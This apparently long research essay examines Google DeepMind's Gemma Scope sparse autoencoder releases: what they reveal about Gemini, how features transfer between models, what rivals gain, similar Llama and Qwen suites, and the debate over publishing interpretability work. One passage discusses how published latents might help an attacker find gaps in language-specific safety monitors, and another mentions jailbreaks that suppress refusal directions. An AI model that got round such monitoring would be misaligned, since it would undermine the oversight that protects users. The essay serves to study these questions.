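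SAE files contain no text, so any leak of training data would come from the example passages published with them. A company could avoid this by taking those passages from public text instead of its private training data. In one test of the first suite, Google DeepMind used prompts from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's private fine-tuning data and published only the error measurements.

The labels might still show which subjects the data covered. If a model has several latents for one obscure programming language, it probably saw a lot of code in that language. Outsiders can already learn this kind of thing by asking the model questions. Li found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could name specific challenges from several years of a hacking contest at a Chinese university, so its training data probably included material about the contest. With a catalogue of latents, outsiders would not have to guess what to ask.

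If Google published SAEs for both the base and chat versions of Gemini, as it did for Gemma 3, an outsider could compare them for evidence about post-training. Without running Gemini, they could check which latents' directions had changed most and read those latents' labels. The comparison might show that post-training had strongly affected, say, medical advice, but it wouldn't reveal the training examples or the method. Some of the changes might also come from retraining the SAE.

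Safeguards are a more sensitive subject. If Google monitored Gemini with a latent that missed other languages, as Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" latent missed French, published examples might help an attacker find the gap. However, Google uses probes for monitoring, and the attacker couldn't read Gemini's activations to check whether a prompt had escaped detection. The attacker couldn't steer Gemini either, because customers can't change its activations. An attacker would still have to send prompts and see what happened, as attackers do now.

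### Would Google have lost much?

The main argument for keeping such tools private is that they would reveal information about layers that API attacks don't reach. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer and saw "no obvious methodology" for going further. Khilar argues that the obstacle is fundamental, because very different internal numbers can produce identical outputs. In a small artificial model, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one table could change without affecting any answer, so queries could never recover them. The model is far simpler than Gemini, but it shows why better attacks may not be enough. SAEs and transcoders for every layer would give outsiders information they may be unable to get any other way.

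Publication would also be permanent. Google could change its API after the 2024 attack, but it couldn't take back downloaded files, which someone might later combine with a new attack. For example, an attack on the last layer gives the final activations up to an unknown rotation, and an SAE for that layer might help identify the rotation. The attacker could then run that SAE without Gemini's weights. No one has shown that this would work, but a company would have to consider it before publishing.

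None of these files, however, would let a rival run Gemini. Khilar's example also weakens the case for secrecy, because someone who only wants a model that behaves like Gemini has no use for numbers that never affect its answers.

Knowing Gemini's exact width and depth may not help a rival much either. When the Gemma Team compared a deeper and a wider network, each with 9 billion parameters, the deeper one averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks and the wider one 50.8. Training methods made a bigger difference in another experiment in *Gemma 2*, where a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with distillation from a larger model and 60.3 without it. A rival that copied Gemini's dimensions would still need the training data, the methods and the computing power.

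Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning a model's last layer. They left open whether attacks like theirs are a greater threat than distillation using the answers a rival gets through the API. A rival can attempt distillation whether or not a company publishes any SAEs.

How much Google would have lost therefore depends on which tools it published. A residual stream SAE for a single layer would have revealed Gemini's exact width and a set of directions that outsiders couldn't use. That is a small loss, although OpenAI asked for GPT-3.5 Turbo's width to be withheld, so a company may care about even one such number. A suite as complete as Gemma Scope 2 would have revealed much more, because its transcoders would have approximated a large part of the model. The weights would still have been the main secret, but Google would have had good reason to treat the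 transcoders as a partial disclosure of them.

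## What does Gemma itself reveal about Gemini?

Google has already disclosed something about Gemini by releasing Gemma, because the two model families share some technology. How much outsiders can learn this way depends on how similar the models are internally, which Google has described only in general terms.

### What Google says the two families share

Google has described the link differently for each generation:

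| Generation | Google's account of the link | Tokenizer | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | Architectures, data and training recipes "inspired by" Gemini | A subset of Gemini's | None described |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Data mixture chosen through experiments like those for Gemini 1.0 | Same as Gemini's | 2B and 9B models, from an unnamed teacher |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | "Codesigned" with Gemini | Same as Gemini 2.0's | All sizes, from an unnamed teacher |
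| Gemma 4 (2026) | Built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3 | Same as Gemini 2.5's | Not described, but pretraining "similar" to Gemma 3's |

Most of these details come from the technical reports, including Google DeepMind's report on the first Gemma models and its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The account of Gemma 4's link with Gemini 3 comes from Google's launch post.

"Research and technology" can include things that have little effect on the finished model. For example, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google trained its larger Gemma 4 models with a system from the Gemini project that continues training on fewer chips when some fail. The system saves time but doesn't determine what the model computes.

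Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma models using two methods it had also used for Gemini. It increased the share of high-quality data towards the end of training, and it added examples of hedging and refusing to reduce hallucination. Outsiders can learn from this how Google approached Gemini's training, but not which texts it used.

Google has also stated differences between the families. Gemini could already handle images and many languages when the first Gemma models were limited to text, mostly in English. Even within Gemma 4, four models are dense, meaning every token passes through the whole network, and one is a mixture-of-experts model. Models built with the same "technology" can therefore have quite different designs.

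Gemma may be more closely related to a small Gemini model than to the flagship. Verdict reports that Android developers can try Gemma 4 in a preview designed for "forward compatibility" with Gemini Nano 4, a version of Gemini for phones. But that compatibility only means that apps written for one should work with the other.

The tokenizer is the clearest example of a component that is identical in Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0. It has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and rules for splitting text into them. Anyone who downloads Gemma 3 can see exactly how Gemini 2.0 splits up a prompt, and that its vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. The vocabulary also hints at what text Google used to build it, since tokenizers usually give common strings their own tokens.

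### Was Gemini the teacher?

Distillation could connect the families more directly. The smaller model, called the student, learns from the probabilities that the larger one, the teacher, gives to each possible next token, not just from the token that actually came next. For each position in the text, the loss in *Gemma 2* is:

L = −Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x)

Here P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

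Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives 0.7 to "mat", 0.2 to "sofa" and 0.1 to "roof". One student gives the same probabilities, and another swaps those for "sofa" and "roof". If the next word is "mat", both students have the same loss in ordinary training, because both gave "mat" 0.7. The distillation loss is 0.80 for the first student and 0.87 for the second, so distillation also trains the second to give "sofa" a higher probability than "roof".

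For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind sampled 256 of the teacher model's next-token scores at each position, favouring more likely tokens. It trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens. No customer could realistically collect that much information about a model through an API. If the teacher was Gemini, Gemma's weights reflect a great deal of Gemini's behaviour.

Google DeepMind doesn't name the teacher it used to distill either generation. For Gemma 2, there are signs that it was the 27B Gemma model, which the team trained without a teacher. *Gemma 2* reports that a test of distillation on a 2B model used a 7B teacher "to keep a ratio similar to our target distillation from 27B to 9B". If the 27B model was the teacher, Gemini's influence on the smaller models was indirect at most.

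Gemma 3's teacher was probably a model whose weights Google has not released. Google DeepMind distilled even the 27B version of Gemma 3, and no earlier Gemma model was larger. Standard distillation also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary so that their token probabilities can be compared. Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, so its teacher probably did too, whereas Gemma 2 had a different vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A Gemini model is the obvious candidate, but Google could also have trained a large model for this purpose and kept it private.

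Google DeepMind also used teachers in post-training. A larger model wrote most of the answers that Gemma 2's chat versions learned to imitate, and Gemma 3's learned from what Google DeepMind calls "a large IT teacher", meaning an instruction-tuned one. For both generations, the team removed examples of "mistaken self-identification". This doesn't show whether the teacher was Gemini. The filter could keep Gemma from learning to call itself Gemini if Gemini had written the answers, but conversations with other chatbots can also get into training data in many other ways.

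### What a student inherits

Even if Gemini was the teacher, distillation would have trained Gemma to match Gemini's outputs, not its internal computations. Khilar's rotation example shows that two models with different directions can produce identical outputs. A student would learn the same thing from either model, so it has to develop its own directions.

Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's width to the student either. The student computes its token scores from its own final activation, so an API attack like the one described earlier could at best find Gemma's width.

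A small student model also can't retain everything from a large teacher model. In Google DeepMind's tests, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 91.8. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemma scored 10.0 and Gemini scored 44.3.

This gap limits what Gemma's latents can show about Gemini. Ferrando and colleagues found some latents in Gemma 2 that activate on names the model recognises and others that activate on names it doesn't. If Gemini has similar features, they probably activate on different names, because Gemini has learned far more facts. A catalogue of Gemma's latents will also lack entries for specialised knowledge that only Gemini has.

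### What Gemma Scope adds to the weights

Outsiders could already train their own SAEs on Gemma, so Gemma Scope didn't reveal anything about the model that they couldn't have found themselves. It gave them a catalogue of labelled latents, which someone studying refusals, for instance, can search instead of training an SAE first.

Outsiders can learn about Gemma's design from its weights and technical reports, without the catalogue. In Gemma 2, global layers, which cover the whole text, alternate with local layers, which cover only the last 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one, and its local layers cover only the last 1,024 tokens.

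Google DeepMind made this change to save memory on long prompts, and designed Gemma 3 to run on phones, laptops and high-end graphics cards. The flagship Gemini models run on Google's own servers, where a different compromise might be better. So an outsider can't assume Gemini has the same pattern of layers, even though Google designed the families together.

The catalogue is more useful for questions about what a model has learned, since its labels are some evidence of which subjects Gemma's training data covered. Gemini's data may have covered the same subjects, but Google hasn't said how much data the two model families share.

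Google DeepMind used prompts from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's fine-tuning data to test the first suite. But Gemma answered the prompts, so the results don't show what Gemini computes when it receives them. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly because the prompts are private.

Google DeepMind took public prompts for the second suite's chat SAEs from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so outsiders can generate similar training data. It doesn't say whether it chose public prompts for this reason or to avoid using Gemini's data.

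### Reusing an SAE on a related model

A latent found in Gemma can apply to Gemini only if the two models have similar features. The most encouraging evidence is that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B preserved the chat version's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat version.

*SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which come from other companies. On Mistral's chat model, the base model's SAE preserved predictions nearly as well as one trained on the chat model, although it used more latents. The base model's SAE failed on fewer than 1% of activations, which were unusually large and mostly came from special tokens, such as the one marking the start of a text.

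The researchers fixed that problem by training the base model's SAE on another 5 million tokens, whereas training a chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million.

This is the easy case because fine-tuning starts with the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the directions hardly move. Suppose the base model represents cats with the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning shifts this to (0.98, 0.2). A latent that reads the direction (1, 0) now gives "cat" a score of 0.98 instead of 1. A separately trained model might represent cats with (0, 1), and the same latent would give "cat" a score of 0.

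Gemma 1 2B is an exception that supports this explanation. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs for its base version didn't work on its chat version, and that the two versions' weights differed by an unusually large amount. Another group also found that SAEs for a Gemma 2B model did much worse after the model was fine-tuned, though some individual latents may have carried over.

Google's reports don't describe any Gemma model as starting from Gemini's weights. If fine-tuning alone can stop an SAE from working, there is little reason to expect a Gemma SAE to work unchanged on Gemini.

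### Do separately trained models share features?

An SAE might still carry over if researchers first convert one model's activations into the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with an affine map:

y ≈ Ax + b

Here x is an activation from one model, y is an activation from the other model on the same text, A is a table of learned numbers, and b is a learned offset. In the cat example, a map that rotates every direction by a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the latent can be used in the second model. x and y can have different numbers of entries, so a map can connect a small model with a large one.

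Chen and colleagues used these maps to transfer SAEs between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models "learn highly similar representation spaces". Starting from a smaller model's SAE could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. Probes and steering vectors also transferred well. But features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from those related to text structure, so success with one kind doesn't guarantee success with another.

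These results make it more likely that Gemini shares many of Gemma's features. The size difference is a reason for caution, since Li's rough estimate of Gemini 2.5 Pro's size is about 100 times the size of the largest Gemma 3 model. Outsiders also can't build a map from Gemma to Gemini, because that requires activations from both models on the same texts.

Other evidence suggests that individual latents are less reliable, even within one model. The research group EleutherAI trained pairs of SAEs on the same MLP in Pythia-160m, a small open-weight model. The SAEs in each pair received the same data in the same order but started from different random weights.

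EleutherAI then paired the latents to maximize their average cosine similarity, which can give different pairs from matching the closest latents first. Suppose latent A1 in one SAE has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 in the other and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Matching the closest latents first pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 raises the average to 0.825.

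The pairs fell into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group. When researchers applied this kind of matching to Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, only 30% of the latents had a close counterpart. Those latents tended to have similar meanings to their counterparts, while the rest were usually unrelated to their partners. Smaller models and smaller SAEs tended to have more latents in common.

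Even if Google trained an SAE on Gemini and found no equivalent of a particular Gemma latent, Gemini might still represent the concept, because a second SAE trained on Gemma might lack that latent too.

These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Two models can contain much of the same information even if two SAEs divide it up differently, as the earlier "red triangle" example suggests.

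Latents that reappear when someone retrains an SAE are better candidates for features that Gemini shares. The second suite includes some Gemma 3 SAEs trained from different random starting points, so researchers can look for such latents there. Finding the same feature in an unrelated model from another company is also useful evidence, because the feature is then more likely to be one that language models commonly learn. Ferrando and colleagues' work on known and unknown names, for example, covered Llama 3.1 8B as well as Gemma.

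### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can be certain that Gemma shares its tokenizer with Gemini, at least for the Gemini versions that Google names. They can also be fairly confident that Google used many of the same training methods for both families, including distillation, which *Gemma 2* notes was used for Gemini 1.5.

Gemini very likely also has some internal representation of common concepts, such as different languages or well-known people. But Gemma adds little evidence for this, because Gemini's own answers already show that it can use these concepts.

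Claims about particular latents or mechanisms are much less certain. Suppose researchers found that a jailbreak works on Gemma by suppressing one direction involved in refusals. Google would have good reason to look for the same weakness in Gemini, but outsiders couldn't conclude that Gemini had it. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google puts Gemma 4 through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Two models can pass the same evaluation for different internal reasons, so this doesn't show that their safeguards work alike.

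Failing to find something in Gemma is even weaker evidence about Gemini. If researchers searched Gemma 3 27B for a feature related to deception and found nothing, the SAE might have missed it, or a larger model might have developed one that Gemma lacks.

### The test that would settle it

Google could measure the similarity directly because it has access to both models' activations. It could run Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 on the same texts, and the tokens would line up exactly because the models share a tokenizer. It could then fit an affine map between their activations, use it to transfer a Gemma Scope 2 SAE to Gemini, and measure delta loss. If the transferred SAE did about as well as one trained on Gemini, much of Gemma's feature catalogue would probably apply to Gemini.

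Alternatively, Google could train a crosscoder on both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders that learn one dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which lets researchers track how concepts change. A similar crosscoder for Gemma and Gemini could show which latents both models use. Google would have to check for the artefacts that paper addresses before concluding that a latent belonged to only one model.

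A fair test would also need two comparisons. Google should train a second SAE on Gemini from a different random start, to see how much two SAEs trained on the same model differ. It should also try transferring an SAE to Gemini from an unrelated open-weight model, such as Qwen. If that worked as well as transferring one from Gemma, the similarity would probably come from what language models have in common rather than from technology that Google's models share.

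Finally, Google could steer Gemini with the transferred directions. Gemma declined a question about a famous player when steered with the "unknown name" direction. If the transferred direction had the same effect on Gemini, and random directions didn't, this would be strong evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

Outsiders can first try most of this test on open models, by transferring SAEs from Gemma 3 4B to 27B, or from Gemma to Qwen. If those transfers failed, a transfer to Gemini would look less promising. Even if they succeeded, someone at Google would still have to try one on Gemini.

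## What know-how can other developers take from the releases?

Google DeepMind's SAEs are of little direct use to a company that wants to study its own closed model, because they only work on Gemma's activations. The two technical papers are more useful to such a company because they describe how Google DeepMind trained the tools, including the settings, the engineering and a method that failed.

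### What Google DeepMind shared and what it kept

| Item | What outsiders get | Use on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer tools | All the weights, under CC BY 4.0 | Very limited |
| Training settings | Most of the values | A good starting point |
| System for storing and serving activations | A description, with figures for disk space and speed | Works for any model |
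| Method for starting multi-layer tools from single-layer ones | A description of the steps | Works for any model |
| Penalty on over-active latents | A description, without its exact formula or strength | Works for any JumpReLU SAE |
| Mishax, a library for modifying model code | The code, under Apache 2.0 | Not tied to Gemma |
| Training text | Only the chat prompts, which were already public | Not needed |
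| Stored activations | Nothing | Not needed |
| Training code | Apparently nothing | Would have saved work |

The settings include the learning rate (7 × 10⁻⁵), which controls how far each training step moves the SAE's parameters. Google DeepMind also gives the width of the window it used to train the JumpReLU thresholds, 0.001. It chose this width because a wide window made the SAEs rebuild activations less accurately, while a narrow one could keep the thresholds from training at all.

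Google DeepMind divides each layer's activations by a fixed number that brings their average squared length to 1, so one set of SAE training settings works across layers. Without this step, developers would normally have to search for new settings at every layer, because activations at different layers can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Suppose the average squared length is 100 at one layer and 10,000 at another, and an SAE's squared error is 20% of that at both. The errors are then 20 and 2,000, so the same penalty λ for each active latent would matter 100 times more at the first layer. After scaling, both errors are 0.2, and the penalty matters equally at both layers.

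The second paper omits more details than the first. It doesn't give the strength of the sparsity penalty, the sizes of the Matryoshka groups or the number of training tokens, so a rival would have to find good values by experiment.

Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed means reading more than 1 gibibyte of activations per second from disk. If five SAEs for the same layer each read the data separately, the disks would have to supply five times as much. To avoid this, Google DeepMind's storage servers read each batch once, held it in memory and passed it to every SAE in training. When one training run fell behind, the servers read the data again to supply the batches it had missed. The paper says that a team may do better to generate activations during training instead of storing them if it has little disk space, has slow disks or has already chosen its settings.

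Other developers building multi-layer tools can skip an approach that failed for Google DeepMind. The team first tried joining the most general latents from several single-layer SAEs, but this produced many duplicates because SAEs at different layers often contain the same concept. To avoid duplicates, the team worked through the layers in order. Each time it chose a latent, such as one for "red" at an early layer, it went through each later SAE and excluded the latent that responded most strongly to the same direction. It then started training with many active latents and lowered the number over 50,000 steps.

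The penalty on over-active latents depends on each latent's frequency, which is the share of activations in a batch on which it is active. For example, a latent active on 512 of 4,096 activations has a frequency of 12.5%. An earlier version of this penalty replaced the ordinary sparsity penalty, but the second suite uses both.

Google DeepMind's *Mishax* is a Python library that runs another program's code with small changes. Researchers can use it to read or alter a model's activations at any point without maintaining their own copy of the model's code. Google DeepMind used it to adapt its tools to new Gemma models and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The library seems to have attracted modest interest, with 134 stars and eight forks in one snapshot of its GitHub page.

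Neither technical paper links to the code that trained the SAEs. Both credit a team member with the "open sourcing of code and weights", a phrase that may refer only to Mishax and the tutorials.

Withholding the training text makes it harder for academics to reproduce the SAEs exactly, but it would hardly slow a rival, which has its own text. The stored activations would be useless for studying another model. Even for Gemma, downloading the first suite's 20 pebibytes at a gigabyte per second would take about 260 days. Early-layer activations depend heavily on the current token, so publishing them might have let people reconstruct some of the private text.

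A rival company might still get some use out of the trained SAEs. It has access to activations from both Gemma and its own model, so it could use Chen and colleagues' affine maps to convert a Gemma Scope SAE into a starting point for training an SAE on its own model. This might save less compute than it did in their experiments if the two models are unrelated, especially if they split text into different tokens.

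### What the licences control

The SAE files have a permissive licence (CC BY 4.0), but running the SAEs requires Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, which have a custom licence.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* count offering Gemma to other people through an API as "distribution". Their definition of "Model Derivatives" includes modified versions of Gemma and "works based on Gemma". An SAE that an outsider trains on Gemma 2 could arguably be such a work, so Google's terms might apply when the outsider shares it. Google avoided this uncertainty for its own SAEs by giving them a separate licence.

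When the first Gemma models came out, the software developer Simon Willison noticed another condition in the terms, which required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma" (Willison, 2024). This could be awkward for interpretability researchers, because an SAE for one version may not work on the next. Willison later added that such clauses weren't uncommon, and Google may have changed the wording since.

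Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence is simpler. It lists no prohibited uses and mainly requires people who pass on copies to include the licence and copyright notices. Seroter (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, calls it "commercially permissive". Google also sees a benefit for itself, describing open technology in another launch post as "good for our company". But for now, researchers who want Google DeepMind's official tools have to accept the older terms, because there are none for Gemma 4.

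None of these licences stops a rival from using what it reads, because copyright covers the text of a paper and the code in a library, but not the ideas in them. A company can adopt Google DeepMind's learning rate, or write its own version of the multi-layer method, without accepting any licence. A patent could still restrict a method. CC BY 4.0 grants no patent rights, while Apache 2.0 grants the patent rights needed to use the code it covers.

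### What Google DeepMind took from others

Google DeepMind's second suite depends heavily on other laboratories' published work. Anthropic introduced both crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, and Google DeepMind tested its versions of them with Anthropic's methods for drawing attribution graphs and measuring each latent's influence. A smaller detail, subtracting the decoder's bias from an activation before encoding it, comes from a 2023 Anthropic paper.

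Google DeepMind adapted OpenAI's sparse kernels, low-level routines that avoid unnecessary arithmetic, for its own chips. In a dictionary of 262,000 latents with 50 active, an ordinary decoder multiplies every direction by its strength, even though nearly all the strengths are zero. A sparse kernel processes only the 50 active latents. Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs, developed the version that Google DeepMind adapted.

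Google DeepMind published its adaptation of the kernels in an appendix for anyone who wants to train similar tools. The appendix is unclear about which released tools benefited from it. It describes using the kernels for multi-layer tools, but also says the team didn't find it worthwhile to extend them to JumpReLU SAEs, the only kind of SAE in the release.

Matryoshka training came from Bussmann and colleagues. Researchers outside Google DeepMind proposed the JumpReLU function in 2020 as a defence against attacks on neural networks, and Google DeepMind contributed a way to train SAEs with it.

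People at competing companies also write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the ideas a rival finds in the Gemma Scope papers are therefore ones that it or its competitors had already shared.

### Suites for Llama and Qwen

Researchers outside Google have since released similar suites for other open-weight models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, covered a model from Meta. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite from Alibaba's Qwen Team. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added SAEs for the chat versions of some Qwen models.

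| | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2024 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| Version | Base | Base, except one chat model | Chat |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output, plus transcoders | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output |
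| Training text | Public (SlimPajama) | Private | Public (FineWeb-Edu) |

Llama Scope resembles the first Gemma Scope most closely. It contains 256 SAEs and transcoders, two for each of four positions in all 32 layers. Like Google DeepMind, Zhengfu He and colleagues suggested research projects for their suite. They also cited Google DeepMind's finding that SAEs work nearly as well with two bytes per number as with four, although Google DeepMind had tested this on finished SAEs, whereas they used two bytes during training.

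He and colleagues based their training on OpenAI's TopK design. Once training was under way, their SAEs kept exactly 50 latents active for each token. After training, they replaced this rule with a threshold that left 50 active on average, which made the finished SAEs work like JumpReLU ones with almost no loss of accuracy.

They also rejected Google DeepMind's approach to storage. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation in Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8,000. They generated activations as needed so that a university group could train an SAE on a single high-end graphics card. But training SAEs of two widths at the same position then requires generating the same activations twice.

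Their reasons for releasing the suite were much like Google DeepMind's. They wanted to spare others the cost of training and give researchers a "common language" for comparing results. They went further than Google DeepMind by publishing their training code.

Qwen-Scope has two SAEs for every layer of its seven models, 544 in total. It includes mixture-of-experts models, unlike either Gemma Scope suite. Deng and colleagues cite Gemma Scope as background, but the training methods they credit come from other groups. They use OpenAI's TopK remedy for latents that never activate, and a rule from Marks and colleagues for discarding unusually large activations.

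Deng and colleagues at Alibaba had a more practical purpose than Google DeepMind. They wanted to support research, but they also present SAEs as tools for developing models, including for choosing training data. Their conditions prohibit using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research, and violators will lose their authorisation. The Gemma Scope files' CC BY 4.0 licence has no such limit.

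The researchers behind the chat suite wanted to study the versions that people use and let others reproduce their work with public text. Missing details can cause trouble even for people who only use finished SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares suites from several developers, notes that Qwen-Scope doesn't specify the size above which its team discards activations. By contrast, the study could use the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope weights directly.

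### An attempt to make training cheaper

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, tried to reduce the cost of covering a whole model. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so they trained one SAE for each group of similar layers instead of one for each layer. The saving is:

saving = 1 − (A + G × T) / (A + L × T)

Here A is the compute needed to generate the activations, T is the compute needed to train one SAE, L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups. For example, if a model has 24 layers in 12 groups, generating activations takes 4 units of compute and training each SAE takes 1, then the total falls from 28 units to 16, a 43% reduction.

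Ghilardi and colleagues' grouped SAEs cut training compute by up to half, with slightly worse reconstruction. Training smaller SAEs on every layer saved the same amount but gave poorer results. On Pythia 1B, the smaller SAEs left 18.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 18.2% for the grouped SAEs. But this was the largest model they tried, and they only covered the residual stream, so the saving might be different for a suite like Gemma Scope. They published their code, which uses TopK rather than Google DeepMind's JumpReLU.

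### How much did the releases speed rivals up?

Google DeepMind's largest American rivals didn't need Gemma Scope to start training SAEs. Before its release, Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Both companies had published papers about their methods.

Smaller groups also had alternatives. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on two small Qwen3 models with the sparsify library, using its default settings and public text. It used TopK, as did Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and Group-SAE. More of these projects would probably have adopted Google DeepMind's training recipe if it had given developers a large advantage.

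This evidence is incomplete because companies with closed models rarely reveal which published advice they follow. A laboratory building a large suite in private could have saved weeks by copying the storage system or the training settings without outsiders knowing.

The second suite may have helped rivals more than the first, at least with multi-layer tools. Anthropic had already explained what cross-layer transcoders do, but Google DeepMind describes its method of initializing them from single-layer tools as new. A company that already has SAEs for every layer of its own model could use the method immediately, though it would still have to pay for the rest of the training.

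## Could the tools help a rival build a more capable model?

A rival that learns to train SAEs gains little unless they help it build a more capable model. The concern is that understanding how a model works may show how to train a better one, in which case free interpretability tools would speed up every developer, including careless ones. Researchers have already used SAEs to raise small models' mathematics scores by a few points. But simpler methods achieve part of the same gain, and the models in these experiments are much weaker than Gemini.

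### The case for keeping interpretability private

*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways interpretability could make models more capable. A change meant to make a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient. A finding might give another researcher the idea for a better design. The tools might also shorten trial and error, because a team that can check whether fine-tuning has taught a model some concept can try more versions in the same time.

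In 2023 there was little evidence that interpretability research made models more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. But they knew of two papers on improving models, and the papers' authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads had motivated the work. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, the head makes "Potter" more likely to be predicted next.

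The discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concerns H3, a language model design that relies much less on attention than usual. One commenter recalls that AI safety researchers had worried that H3 was a capability gain resulting from interpretability, and that this worry helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The same commenter thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much either way. The discussion also includes the claim that building extra structure into neural networks has nearly always failed to help in the long run, with a few exceptions such as attention and the connections that carry the residual stream past each layer.

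A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued more generally that "it's all one tech tree", meaning that the knowledge needed to control a model is mostly the same as the knowledge needed to improve it. One contributor to the post, identified only as Lucius, thinks alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2. Someone who could do that could probably also design much better models.

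Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability's usefulness for safety and for capabilities will grow together. If they are right, that weakens the most obvious defence of publishing, which is that interpretability has hardly improved any models so far. The lack of capability gains may only show that the tools are still too weak to help much with either.

### The case for publishing anyway

Several people replied that secrecy would do more harm. One commenter on the post argued that a shared finding speeds up interpretability far more than it speeds up work on making models more capable, because far fewer people work on interpretability. That holds unless interpretability is unusually useful for improving models, which the commenter doubted.

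One writer compares interpretability tools to early cars and software libraries, which became good through thousands of small improvements by their users. The writer argues that keeping the tools private would prevent most of those improvements, and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if anyone could then easily look inside a model. This argument supports releasing a public suite like Gemma Scope, although it was made a year before Google DeepMind did so.

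Stephen Casper, another contributor to the post, pointed out that many methods for making a network more interpretable make it perform worse. He also thought researchers should often avoid work that is too dangerous to publish. Nate Soares preferred a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to make models more capable.

Neel Nanda, whose team later built Gemma Scope, firmly favoured publishing interpretability research. He thought interpretability had done little for either safety or capabilities because "we aren't very good at it". He worried about results that would directly help someone improve a model, but thought tracing every indirect effect was too hard and too paralysing. He also expected that using interpretability to guide training would easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and wanted researchers to try it.

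Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share research, showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. They consider basic insights into how networks function riskier than detection methods such as probes. In a note to the post, they apply this to superposition, the overlapping of features that SAEs are meant to untangle, and judge a "sparse coding scheme" less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers. An SAE is a sparse coding scheme, so by this standard Gemma Scope falls towards the safer end.

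*Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* argues that analysis has already led to numerous fundamental improvements, citing the long study of attention, including attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention without contributing much meaning). It calls for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. But much of the work it cites was informal and relied on intuition and experiment, so this example supports the worry about interpretability as a whole more than the worry about large sets of SAEs.

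### Blocking an unwanted lesson

Since that debate, researchers have begun to use SAEs in training. One use is to stop a model from learning patterns in its fine-tuning examples that the developer didn't want there.

*Qwen-Scope*, the report on Alibaba's suite, deals with a minor but embarrassing case. A model that is answering in English sometimes slips into Chinese. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model good answers but gives it no explicit signal that the slip is wrong. The Qwen Team found that the score of a latent for Chinese rises over the few tokens before the slip, and that subtracting the latent's direction at that point makes slips rarer. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

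L = L_text + λ × average of Σ max(0, f(x) − α)

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the latents for Chinese, f(x) is a latent's score on text in another language, and α is its normal score on that language. Suppose a latent for Chinese normally scores −1 on English text. If its score rises to 2, the penalty is 3, and if it stays at −1 or below, there is no penalty.

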